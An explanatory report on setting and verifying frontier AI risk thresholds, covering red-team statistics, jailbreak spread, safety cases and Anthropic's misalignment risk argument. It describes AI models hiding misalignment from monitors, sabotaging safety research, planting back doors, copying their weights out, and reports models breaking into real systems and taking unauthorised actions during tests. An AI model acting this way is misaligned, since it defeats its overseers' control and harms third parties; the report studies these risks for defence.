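Weighing costs against benefits seems more principled, because a technology that might cure diseases could justify more risk than one that saves a little time. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm equals the benefit when the yearly probability of catastrophe is 0.5%. If the company's economists put the benefits at $500 billion, the acceptable probability rises to 5%. The result depends heavily on benefit forecasts that a company has a strong incentive to inflate, and on the dollar value assigned to human lives.

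Shipping regulators have tried to set an acceptable level of risk by weighing it against benefits. They estimated aviation's benefit to society per death, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of gaps in current practice, describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify, and decisions about frontier AI involve both.

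Researchers can also ask the public how much risk it would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians that Noetel helped to run. In the survey, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

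These answers are good evidence that many people want much less risk than experts think they face, but they don't establish a threshold. Noetel puts the risk of death in commercial aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. People who support a delay that lowers the risk to 0.5% also may not find 0.5% acceptable. The main objection to surveys is that answers about small probabilities and unfamiliar disasters can depend on the wording of the questions.

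The last method is a political decision by a legislature or a regulator answerable to it. They can use all the other methods as evidence, and voters can remove the people who chose badly. But politicians may avoid stating how many deaths they would tolerate, and companies can lobby them. New York apparently dropped a ban on "unreasonable" risk, and even that ban did not include a number. A national decision also affects people who had no vote in it. Raman and colleagues note that a rich country could withstand infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic elsewhere.

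### Marginal and absolute risk

A threshold can limit the risk that a model adds, called marginal risk, or the total risk, called absolute risk. This choice can change whether a model may be released. Suppose one rule allows a release to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophic cyberattack, and another caps the total yearly risk at 0.4%. The table applies both rules to the same imaginary model at different release dates.

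| Time of release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Limit on added risk | Limit on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any similar model | 0.05% | 0.25% | Fails by adding 0.20 points | Passes |
| After several similar models | 0.45% | 0.50% | Passes by adding 0.05 points | Fails |

The late release illustrates the best argument for counting marginal risk. If the developer withheld its model, the risk would still be 0.45%, because attackers could use the models already available. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They want the increase expressed in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

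To estimate marginal risk, analysts need a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, starting from how often an event happened in the past, and then adds the models' effect. It notes that scenarios in which AI escapes human control have no such baseline. All of that risk comes from AI, so a developer can't justify its contribution by comparing it with the risk that already existed.

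The main argument against using marginal risk as the standard is that small additions accumulate. If ten models each add 0.09 points, each passes the test in the example, but together they raise the yearly risk by 0.9 points. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, calls this "risk creep". Each release can also become part of the baseline for the next one, which makes the next one look safer.

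A company can prevent this by using a fixed baseline. When the Forum surveyed its members' frameworks, Anthropic compared the risks its models posed before mitigation with the state of the world in 2023. Microsoft compared a model with the tools and information available at the time, including models whose weights anyone can download. Meta asked whether a model enabled something that was not possible with existing resources, including other frontier models. Under Meta's approach, if a competitor recklessly released a dangerous model, an equally dangerous Meta model could become acceptable.

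The Forum objects that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead. That is a real disadvantage for the developer, but a rising baseline puts everyone else at greater risk. Raman and colleagues are especially worried about models with downloadable weights, because a company cannot withdraw the weights after publishing them. They reject the practice of comparing each such release with the last one, calling it a "slippery slope". A shared budget would address this more directly by counting every addition to risk against a fixed total, if regulators could solve the problem of attribution.

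### Thresholds in words

Most companies use phrases such as "significant uplift", where uplift means how much more someone can do with a model than without it. They have good reasons to prefer words to numbers. The Frontier Model Forum explains that nuclear engineers can often work from records of how frequently components fail, while AI developers have few records and depend on experts' opinions. A figure like 0.25% could suggest more precision than anyone has. Words also let a company weigh evidence that does not fit into a formula, and they make it harder to prove that the company broke its promise.

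But two competent assessors can interpret the same words differently. In a hypothetical trial, 100 novices attempt a laboratory task using only the internet, and another 100 also have the model's help. Ten succeed in the first group and 16 in the second. One assessor calls the increase significant because the model raised the success rate by 60%, while another disagrees because 84 of the 100 people with the model still failed. A statistician might also disagree, but because a gap of six could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

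If the company chooses the assessor, it can in effect choose the answer after seeing the result. Outsiders can't tell whether two companies that both found "no significant uplift" applied the same standard, and a company can become more lenient over the years without changing the policy's wording.

Raman and colleagues want thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. They define a "substantial" increase as one that is more than merely detectable, and give the example of a 10% improvement in accuracy alone, which could be detectable but not significant. But this definition doesn't specify how large an increase must be to count as substantial.

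They also suggest deciding in advance whether to compare the threshold with the average estimate or with the upper end of its range of uncertainty. Suppose the limit in the imaginary trial was an increase of ten percentage points. The average estimate of six points would pass, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 15, so the model would fail under the more cautious rule. The company would then have to run a larger trial or treat the model as dangerous.

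### Who should choose

The case for letting companies choose their own acceptable level of risk is mostly practical. Companies know their models best, they can revise a threshold within weeks, and no regulator has given them a number to use. Until regulators set a level, Campos and colleagues want companies to state their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the limits used in other industries.

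The objection to letting companies choose the level is that the people who profit from a release would decide how much danger everyone else must accept. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", just as makers of food and medicines may not be the only judges of their products' safety. They also doubt that joint industry projects count as independent, since leading developers provide nearly all the funding. The Frontier Model Forum itself accepts that the final decision on how to trade risks against benefits requires public discussion and appropriate governance.

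There is precedent for governments choosing the acceptable level of risk. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define it in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting it. Raman and colleagues cite a survey of AI experts in which 51–78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

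A government may also have its own reasons to accept more risk, especially if it wants powerful AI for its armed forces. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the military push to adopt AI lets technologists make life-or-death decisions that governing and legislative bodies should make. It also warns that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems.

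The public has the simplest claim to a say in the choice, since it would suffer the harm. Companies have seldom shown that they asked people what level of risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no evidence that Google DeepMind had done so. People can have a view on whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is worth taking even if most of them cannot judge an estimate of biological risk, which is a common objection to asking them.

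These claims conflict less if different groups do different parts of the work. Raman and colleagues propose that researchers and civil society assess how severe the harms to society would be, that governments set the acceptable level of risk, and that developers show that their systems' risk is below it. Public panels could advise on the level without having to check the developers' calculations.

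### Published proposals

A February 2025 paper by Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the most detailed attempts to write such thresholds. It covers eight kinds of risk, including toxic content, discrimination and economic disruption, which company frameworks mostly leave out. For CBRN weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it helps someone plan or carry out an attack substantially more than sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals do. For cyberattacks, models that cross the threshold include those with enough expertise and ingenuity to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks.

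They set these levels low on purpose. For models with downloadable weights, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also think some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because people could bypass or remove nearly all of them at the time. To get below such a threshold, a developer would have to make the model less capable, since a better filter would not count.

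These are mostly capability thresholds, though Raman and colleagues would ideally add probabilities and an explicit tolerance for risk. Their examples of this use placeholders, such as an "x%" increase in the reach of misinformation. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds, which would make it reasonable to publish the wording before anyone can defend the numbers. Crossing some of the thresholds would lead to stricter risk management but would not necessarily stop development.

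Later proposals have given more guidance on how to set a limit than on what the number should be. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to identify a maximum risk above which they will not deploy a system, or will retire it early, and prompts them to ask how they arrived at that maximum. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still listed defining acceptable risk in a way that relates meaningfully to harm as an unsolved problem. It also asked how to track risk across the industry while companies use different baselines.

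## How can a developer estimate the risk that remains after mitigation?

A risk limit is of little use unless a developer can tell whether a model's risk is below it. Analysts can estimate the risk of misuse by splitting the path to harm into steps, estimating a rate for each step and multiplying the rates. Nobody has such rates for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, so developers have to rely on qualitative arguments.

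### Multiplying along the path to harm

Splitting an attack into steps shows where a model's help matters most. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of a cyberattack that requires the intruder to work through a large body of code. If attackers almost never manage that step without a language model, developers should test whether their model can do it and focus their safeguards on that step.

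Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. All of them first try to get help from a model, and its safeguards fail in 5% of these attempts. A person with the model's help succeeds 1% of the time, and a person without it succeeds 0.1% of the time. The number of successful attacks that the model adds each year is:

attempts × share in which safeguards fail × (success rate with help − success rate without)

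This gives 200 × 0.05 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.09, or roughly one extra successful attack every 11 years.

The subtraction matters because the ten people who get past the safeguards might have succeeded anyway. Without the model, the 200 attempts would produce 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 successes a year. With it, they would produce 0.29. A limit on marginal risk applies to the difference of 0.09, and a limit on absolute risk applies to the full 0.29.

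Suppose the developer has set a threshold of 0.01 added successes a year. To meet it, the safeguards can fail in at most 0.01 ÷ (200 × 0.009) of attempts, which is 1 in 180, or about 0.56%. They currently fail nine times as often.

The formula assumes that the model does not change how many people try, which may be wrong. If half of the 200 would never have started without the model, only 0.1 successes a year would have happened without it, so the model adds 0.19 instead of 0.09. If those extra 100 people carried on without help after the model refused, they would still add 0.1 successes a year, so even perfect safeguards would leave the developer far above its threshold. A developer that measures only its safeguards would miss the risk from these extra attempts.

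### How many clean tests are enough?

A red team can test whether the safeguards fail in fewer than 1 in 180 attempts. If the true failure rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer needs enough attempts that safeguards that are too weak would have at most a 5% chance, the conventional cutoff, of showing no failures. With *p* = 1/180, that takes at least 538 attempts.

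The statistical "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* independent attempts without a failure. It comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the failure rate. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *np* ≈ 3. A hundred attempts without a failure therefore support a claim that the safeguards fail at most 3% of the time. In this example, a 3% failure rate could still mean 0.054 added successes a year, over five times the threshold.

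The 95% means that a test of this length would wrongly pass safeguards that were just too weak to qualify about one time in 20. Safeguards that pass do not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely they were to be good enough before the test. If the red team gets through once, it needs about 850 attempts in total to support the same claim. A developer that fixes the fault and starts again faces other problems, which the next section covers.

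In the formula, an attempt is everything one attacker does to get help, which may include many rewordings and several accounts over a period of weeks. A red team that sends 538 questions in an afternoon has therefore not made 538 attempts. If a realistic attempt takes one tester two weeks, 538 attempts take about 21 years of work. Developers can automate some of this work, but they then have to show that automated attacks are as inventive as human ones.

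### One jailbreak, many attackers

The rule of three also requires the attempts to be independent. They often are not, because a jailbreak (a wording that gets past a model's refusals) can spread online within hours. The same problem affects xAI's limit on test answers.

Two sets of safeguards could both fail in 5% of attempts on average but differ in how easily testing reveals the failures. The first might fail at random, so that about ten of the 200 attackers get help every year. The second might work perfectly except in one year out of 20, when someone publishes a jailbreak and all 200 get help. Both add an average of 0.09 successes a year. A red team would almost certainly find the first weakness within 538 attempts. It would probably test the second set in a year without a jailbreak, see no failures, and wrongly conclude that the safeguards meet the standard, when the average is nine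 times what the standard allows.

Testers are also less independent when they share ideas. A red team that makes 538 attempts using variations on six techniques learns a lot about those six but almost nothing about any others. More attempts of the same kind won't help much, but a few new testers with different methods might.

Because jailbreaks spread, the time a developer takes to fix them can matter more than the failure rate on an ordinary day. If a published jailbreak let everyone past the safeguards and attempts were spread evenly over the year, each day would add 200 × 0.009 ÷ 365, or about 0.005 expected successes. About two days would use up the yearly allowance of 0.01. The total would be higher if attackers saved their attempts for such a day.

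*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that estimates the remaining risk from the effort needed to evade its safeguards, rather than from a simple failure rate. Its red team measures that effort, and the developer then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how many would give up before succeeding. The developer keeps testing after release so that it can notice and respond if evasion gets easier.

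In the invented example, suppose half the remaining attackers give up with every ten hours of work required. Evading the safeguards would then have to take about 75 hours for only 1 in 180 attackers to persist. A published jailbreak might cut that time to ten minutes, which would immediately raise the estimated risk. This method is closer to how attacks happen, but it depends on a guess about attackers' patience, and testing by a salaried red team cannot show how patient attackers are.

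### Trials of how much a model helps

The two success rates, 1% and 0.1%, come from a different kind of evidence. Frontier models outperform experts on written tests about laboratory protocols, but these tests do not measure manual skill, or whether novices know what to ask and can apply the answers over weeks of work. An uplift trial measures these abilities directly by comparing people who are given a model with people who have only ordinary resources.

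*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and gave them laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from genetic material. They registered their plan beforehand, and independent judges assessed the results. The models did not help people complete the core workflow; 5.2% of those with models completed it, compared with 6.6% of those without.

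So few people finished that this comparison provides little evidence. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of the individual tasks, and estimated that models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from models hindering novices somewhat to models more than doubling their success rate.

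This uncertainty grows when an attack requires several tasks. Suppose the hypothetical attack requires five, and an unaided person has a 25% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, as before. The table applies the trial's range to each task and assumes that ten attackers a year get past the safeguards.

| Effect of the model on each task | Chance of completing one task | Chance of completing all five | Added successes a year |
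|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times | 18.5% | 0.02% | −0.008 |
| 1.4 times | 35% | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| 2.62 times | 65.5% | 12% | 1.2 |

The same trial could therefore support an estimate that the model slightly reduces risk or that it adds more than one successful attack a year. The safeguards needed to stay below the threshold of 0.01 also depend on the uplift. If uplift is 1.4 times, they can fail in at most about 1 in 86 attempts. If it is 2.62 times, the limit is about 1 in 2,400, and showing that the safeguards meet it would take around 7,200 attempts without a failure. A larger uplift trial could reduce a developer's uncertainty more than years of work on red-teaming.

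The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and later ones are more capable, so the figure of 1.4 may be too low for a model released now. Real attackers may be more motivated than the trial's participants or have more time. A laboratory trial takes months to organise and analyse, so developers usually have a newer model to assess by the time the results appear.

### Expert estimates and cyberattacks

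Analysts ask experts to estimate inputs that no trial can reveal, such as how many people will attempt an attack next year. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses structured expert estimates for the risks of nuclear plants, and suggests that early AI risk models will also have to rely heavily on such estimates. Developers can replace the estimates with measurements as they gather data.

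The most detailed models of this kind concern cyberattacks, where AI already adds to the risk and analysts have more data than in biology. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine of them. Each divides an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders use. Analysts then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does.

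The estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The experts estimate what each of these quantities would be for a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. Developers can then update the risk estimate when a new model scores higher, without consulting the experts again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains the general approach, which is meant to work for weapons, loss of control and manipulation as well, but has been tested most on cyberattacks.

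Experts give ranges as well as best guesses, and analysts combine the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. To see why this helps, suppose that in the invented misuse example the safeguards' failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and the success rate with help is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. The averages are still 5% and 1%.

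| Failure rate of safeguards | Success rate with help | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| 9% | 0.2% | 0.018 |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.034 |
| 9% | 1.8% | 0.306 |

The four results average 0.09, the same as the original estimate, but the highest is about 150 times the lowest, and only one is below the threshold of 0.01. If the inputs are related, so that a model that helps attackers more is also harder to guard, only the first and last rows of the simulation are possible, and the average rises to 0.154. A developer that only multiplied its best guesses would miss both the wide range of results and this increase in the average.

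These models make disagreement more productive because someone who thinks the final number is wrong has to say which input they would change, and others can check whether it makes much difference. But the link between a test score and an attacker's success is still mostly opinion, and a simulation cannot correct an error that all the experts share. The cyber models also use language models to imitate experts. This makes it easy to collect many estimates, but similar language models may all make the same mistake.

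### Safety cases

A developer still has to justify each input to a calculation like this and the way the calculation combines them, and can do so in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective the developer must meet, the arguments that it has met it, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

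A safety case must reach a conclusion about an outcome, so a developer that relies on having followed its own safety framework must also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. This can bring a promise to follow set steps closer to a promise about outcomes, provided that someone has defined "acceptable".

Safety engineers also record doubts, often called defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence is sound. For the invented example, the main claim would be that the model, as released, adds at most 0.01 successful attacks a year. Part of the safety case might look like this:

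| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| At most 200 people a year will try | Crime records and expert estimates | The model may attract people who would not have tried |
| At most 1% succeed with the model's help | An uplift trial | The trial may have tested an older, weaker model |
| Safeguards fail in at most 1 in 180 attempts | 538 attempts without a failure | A shared jailbreak would let many people through at once |
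| Every user faces these safeguards | Records of where the filters run | Some route to the model may bypass them |

The multiplication is the argument that connects these claims. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the four, and the errors are unrelated, it can be only about 81% confident that all four are true. Showing the claims side by side makes this lower combined confidence easier to see.

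The last doubt in the table is realistic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The company had introduced filters in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons, but for the next eleven months they did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, and a model without the filters is still trained to refuse. But a red team that tested only the public product would not have found the gap. In the invented example, if one attacker in 200 used a route with no working safeguards, that alone would account for nearly all of the permitted 1 in 180.

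Buhl and colleagues also sketch a safety case for a whole model. It defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It covers a year of improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with the model. If they improve by more than that, the developer must write a new safety case.

As with aircraft software, testing could not support a limit that strict. If each successful attempt in the invented example killed 1,000 people, the limit would allow the safeguards to fail in only about 1 in 18 million attempts, and testers would need about 54 million attempts without a failure to show that the safeguards met it. The sketch instead uses an inability argument, that the model couldn't cause such a disaster even if it tried. Developers can no longer use that argument once their models are capable of causing one, and Buhl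 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of these more capable systems.

They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Most practitioners think safety cases do, but critics say they create false confidence because a good one is so hard to write or review.

### The objection from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on engineering safety and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. They object mainly to the timing. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin a safety case when they begin designing the system and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs for release, when the developer argues that the finished model is safe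 because tests found nothing wrong.

They compare this with an aircraft engine. Engineers test whether an engine survives hitting a bird, but it is safe mainly because of how they designed it, not because test aircraft didn't crash. An AI developer could similarly change its training data to limit what a model learns about weapons, or consider before it starts whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. It could also examine its own management. Some AI researchers suggest that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weaker systems, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan think they matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

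They also criticize how researchers build the arguments. One published example cites evidence that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence proves this. Another proposal would turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, which would defeat the purpose of a method meant to adapt to each system. They warn that the result could be "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its writers already believed, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

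The invented misuse example has this weakness. Every number in it comes from the end of the process, and the developer considers improving only the safeguards. Training the model on less material about the attack might have reduced the 1% success rate. It would also have protected against jailbreaks and missing filters, because the model would have had less information about the attack to reveal.

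The comparison with engines is limited, though, because an engineer can calculate the stress on a blade before anyone makes it, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. They can start a safety case earlier, but it will then contain more guesses than an aircraft designer would accept. OpenAI's work on documentation for training runs, which a later section describes, is an attempt to start earlier.

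Others doubt that safety cases are the right tool at all. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, because the safety case format encourages bad reasoning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is a good answer in principle, but a company that has already decided to release a model will still be tempted to collect the evidence that supports its decision.

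### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Developers can't apply the misuse formula to misalignment in the same way, because nobody knows how many times a year a model will try to undermine its developer, and there is no baseline to subtract. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate misalignment risk anyway. It covers Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest released model, and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2.

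Anthropic considers the danger that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses that access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. It lists eight ways this could happen. A model could quietly put less effort into safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding back doors in code or by corrupting their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running undetected inside Anthropic. It could also undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

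The argument has eight numbered claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately defeat the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Claims 2 to 6 cover three kinds of misalignment. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a reader's explanation on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic breaks each kind into factors and multiplies them, much as an analyst would for misuse, but uses words in place of most of the numbers.

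| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and present only in some situations | Low expected harm overall (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Low (Claim 5) |

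Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are enough to cover the risk, and Claim 8 is that there is little risk of someone deliberately building a misaligned model.

Claim 3 rests on four lines of evidence. Anthropic did not find severe misalignment in its earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see. Anthropic thinks it somewhat unlikely that these models' particular training produced hidden misalignment. It also found none in its final assessment, which it designed to work even on models that suspect they are being tested. Anthropic rates two of the four conclusions "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely", but treats them together as grounds for a rating of "very unlikely".

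That step would be reasonable if the four lines of evidence were independent, but they are not. The record of earlier models and the final assessment are useful evidence only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment, which Claim 1 asserts. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor starts with a 20% probability that a model is severely misaligned, and thinks a misaligned model would have a 10% chance of possessing covert capabilities. A test catches 90% of misaligned models that lack those capabilities and none that have them. A well-behaved model always passes.

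The probability of misalignment falls from 20% to about 4.5% after the model passes one test, and to about 2.7% after it passes two. More tests can't lower it below about 2.4%, because none of them can detect misalignment in a model that can hide it. If the chance of covert capabilities were 50% instead of 10%, this lower limit would be about 11%. Further testing of the same kind can't replace evidence for Claim 1.

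The argument about mitigation has a similar structure. For harms that Anthropic could reverse, it argues in Claim 5 that a misaligned model would probably act more than once, sometimes where Anthropic monitors, and that Anthropic would detect at least one of these actions and respond. If monitoring caught 30% of harmful actions at random, a model that acted ten times would have a 97% chance of being caught at least once, but it would have no chance of being caught if all ten actions used the same blind spot. This is the same problem as the shared jailbreak, except that the model is the attacker. Repetition also gives no protection against irreversible acts, such as a model copying its weights elsewhere, so Anthropic argues separately that it would probably stop those.

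Anthropic raised its rating of overall risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It is a good sign that the rating can go up, because an assessment that always reached the same answer would be worthless. But readers can't tell from the words alone whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold, and they can't compare either word with a threshold such as 0.01 a year.

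thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, who had been sceptical of such reports, credits Anthropic with disclosing a lot of new information that it did not have to, including some that he found alarming. The LessWrong explanation is also glad that Anthropic made its reasoning explicit, but finds many of the arguments "hand-wavy". It is least satisfied with Claims 7 and 8. In its account, the case for Claim 7 amounts to Anthropic having tried hard to think of other pathways and not found any.

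### What would make the conclusion false?

The conclusion would be weakened most if Claim 1 were false. A model with strong covert capabilities could pass the alignment tests and evade the monitoring, leaving Anthropic with the same clean record it now cites. Claims 2 to 5 would all lose much of their support. The conclusion would then depend heavily on Claim 6, which covers what would happen if a model were misaligned in most situations without anyone knowing. Anthropic says only that it would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case.

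Anthropic names this as the first of four limitations. The others are that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow, that models might recognise tests more often than researchers think, and that misalignment limited to certain situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, adds that Anthropic thinks models may also know more about how it monitors them than its researchers believe. Several of these could come true at once, because a sudden gain in ability could also make a model better at recognising tests and at hiding.

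The conclusion could also be wrong even if Claim 1 is true. A model might do serious damage openly, before anyone could respond, while pursuing an ordinary task. Claim 2 assumes that the misaligned behaviour Anthropic has already seen is no worse than trying too hard to complete the task. Four incidents in summer 2026 tested that assumption. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests because someone had misconfigured the test environment. In the fourth, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In all four cases the models were running without their cyber safeguards, so the incidents are weak evidence about the released products. But they show that a model can cause harm outside its test without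 having a hidden motive.

When Anthropic published the *Risk Report*, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the Mythos 5 incident. The transcripts could show whether the model misunderstood its limits or knowingly ignored them, which bears directly on Claim 2. Anthropic had also become less confident in one part of Claim 3 after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because it had assumed that models would not become so badly misaligned unless someone trained them to.

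Claim 7 would fail if a catastrophe came through a pathway other than the eight considered. Breaking into an unrelated company, as the models did in those tests, does not fit neatly into any of the eight, although these cases were not close to catastrophic. Claim 8 would fail if an insider or an attacker secretly trained a model to serve them. Anthropic argues that this would be hard to hide and that few people would have a motive, but this argument is less reassuring about a government than about an individual.

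Outsiders would need access to Anthropic's models and monitoring records to test most of these possibilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They assessed the argument using only Anthropic's internal version of the document, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers with only the document can judge whether the conclusion follows from the claims, but not whether the monitoring works as described. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. The *Risk Report* also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's model. That review would be worthless if Claim 1 were false, because Claude might itself have something to conceal.

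## Can a pass be trusted after repeated fixing and retesting?

A developer with an outcome-based commitment keeps fixing its safeguards and retesting them until a test puts the risk below the threshold, and then releases the model. Each result depends partly on luck, and the developer retests after an unlucky failure but not after a lucky pass. The passing result will therefore tend to make the model look safer than it is.

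Suppose the imaginary developer's model has a true yearly risk of 0.6%, slightly above the 0.5% threshold, and the developer's estimates vary around the true figure with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. About one estimate in six will fall below 0.5%. If the developer allows itself up to ten estimates, it has about an 82% chance of getting one that passes. The average of all ten would be close to 0.6%, but the developer would release the model because of one low estimate.

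### How often does a useless fix pass?

In the misuse example, the safeguards had to get through 538 attempts without a failure. Safeguards that fail 1 time in 180, which is slightly too often, still pass that test about 5% of the time.

Suppose the developer makes ten fixes that achieve nothing and runs a fresh test after each one. The chance that the safeguards fail all ten tests is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that they pass at least one is about 40%. None of the tests was faulty, but someone who saw only the last one would think safeguards this weak had a 5% chance of passing.

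The effect is much smaller if the safeguards are far from good enough:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of at least one pass in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 180 | 5% | 40% |
| 1 in 120 | 1.1% | 11% |
| 1 in 90 | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 20 | Practically none | Practically none |

So if every test is fresh and the attempts are independent, luck mostly helps safeguards that are already close to the limit. That is a problem for a developer that leaves no safety margin, but safeguards that fail nine times as often as the limit allows are unlikely to pass by luck alone.

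Automation could make the number of rounds much larger than ten. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude Sonnet 5 proposed fixes for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and improved them over many iterations. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the measured safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Those fixes evidently had some effect, but if a developer tried fifty useless fixes and ran a fresh test after each, its chance of at least one pass would be about 92%.

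### When the fix fits the test

Writing 538 new attacks after every fix is slow, so a developer in a hurry may reuse the old ones. Safeguards that fail in 5% of attempts would let through about 27 of the 538. If engineers block those 27 and rerun the test, the safeguards are certain to pass, even if they would still fail against 5% of new attacks. The same problem can arise if engineers don't block exact wordings but adjust the safeguards until the failures disappear. They may have fixed a general weakness or only what was peculiar to those 27 attacks, and they can't tell which by repeating the test.

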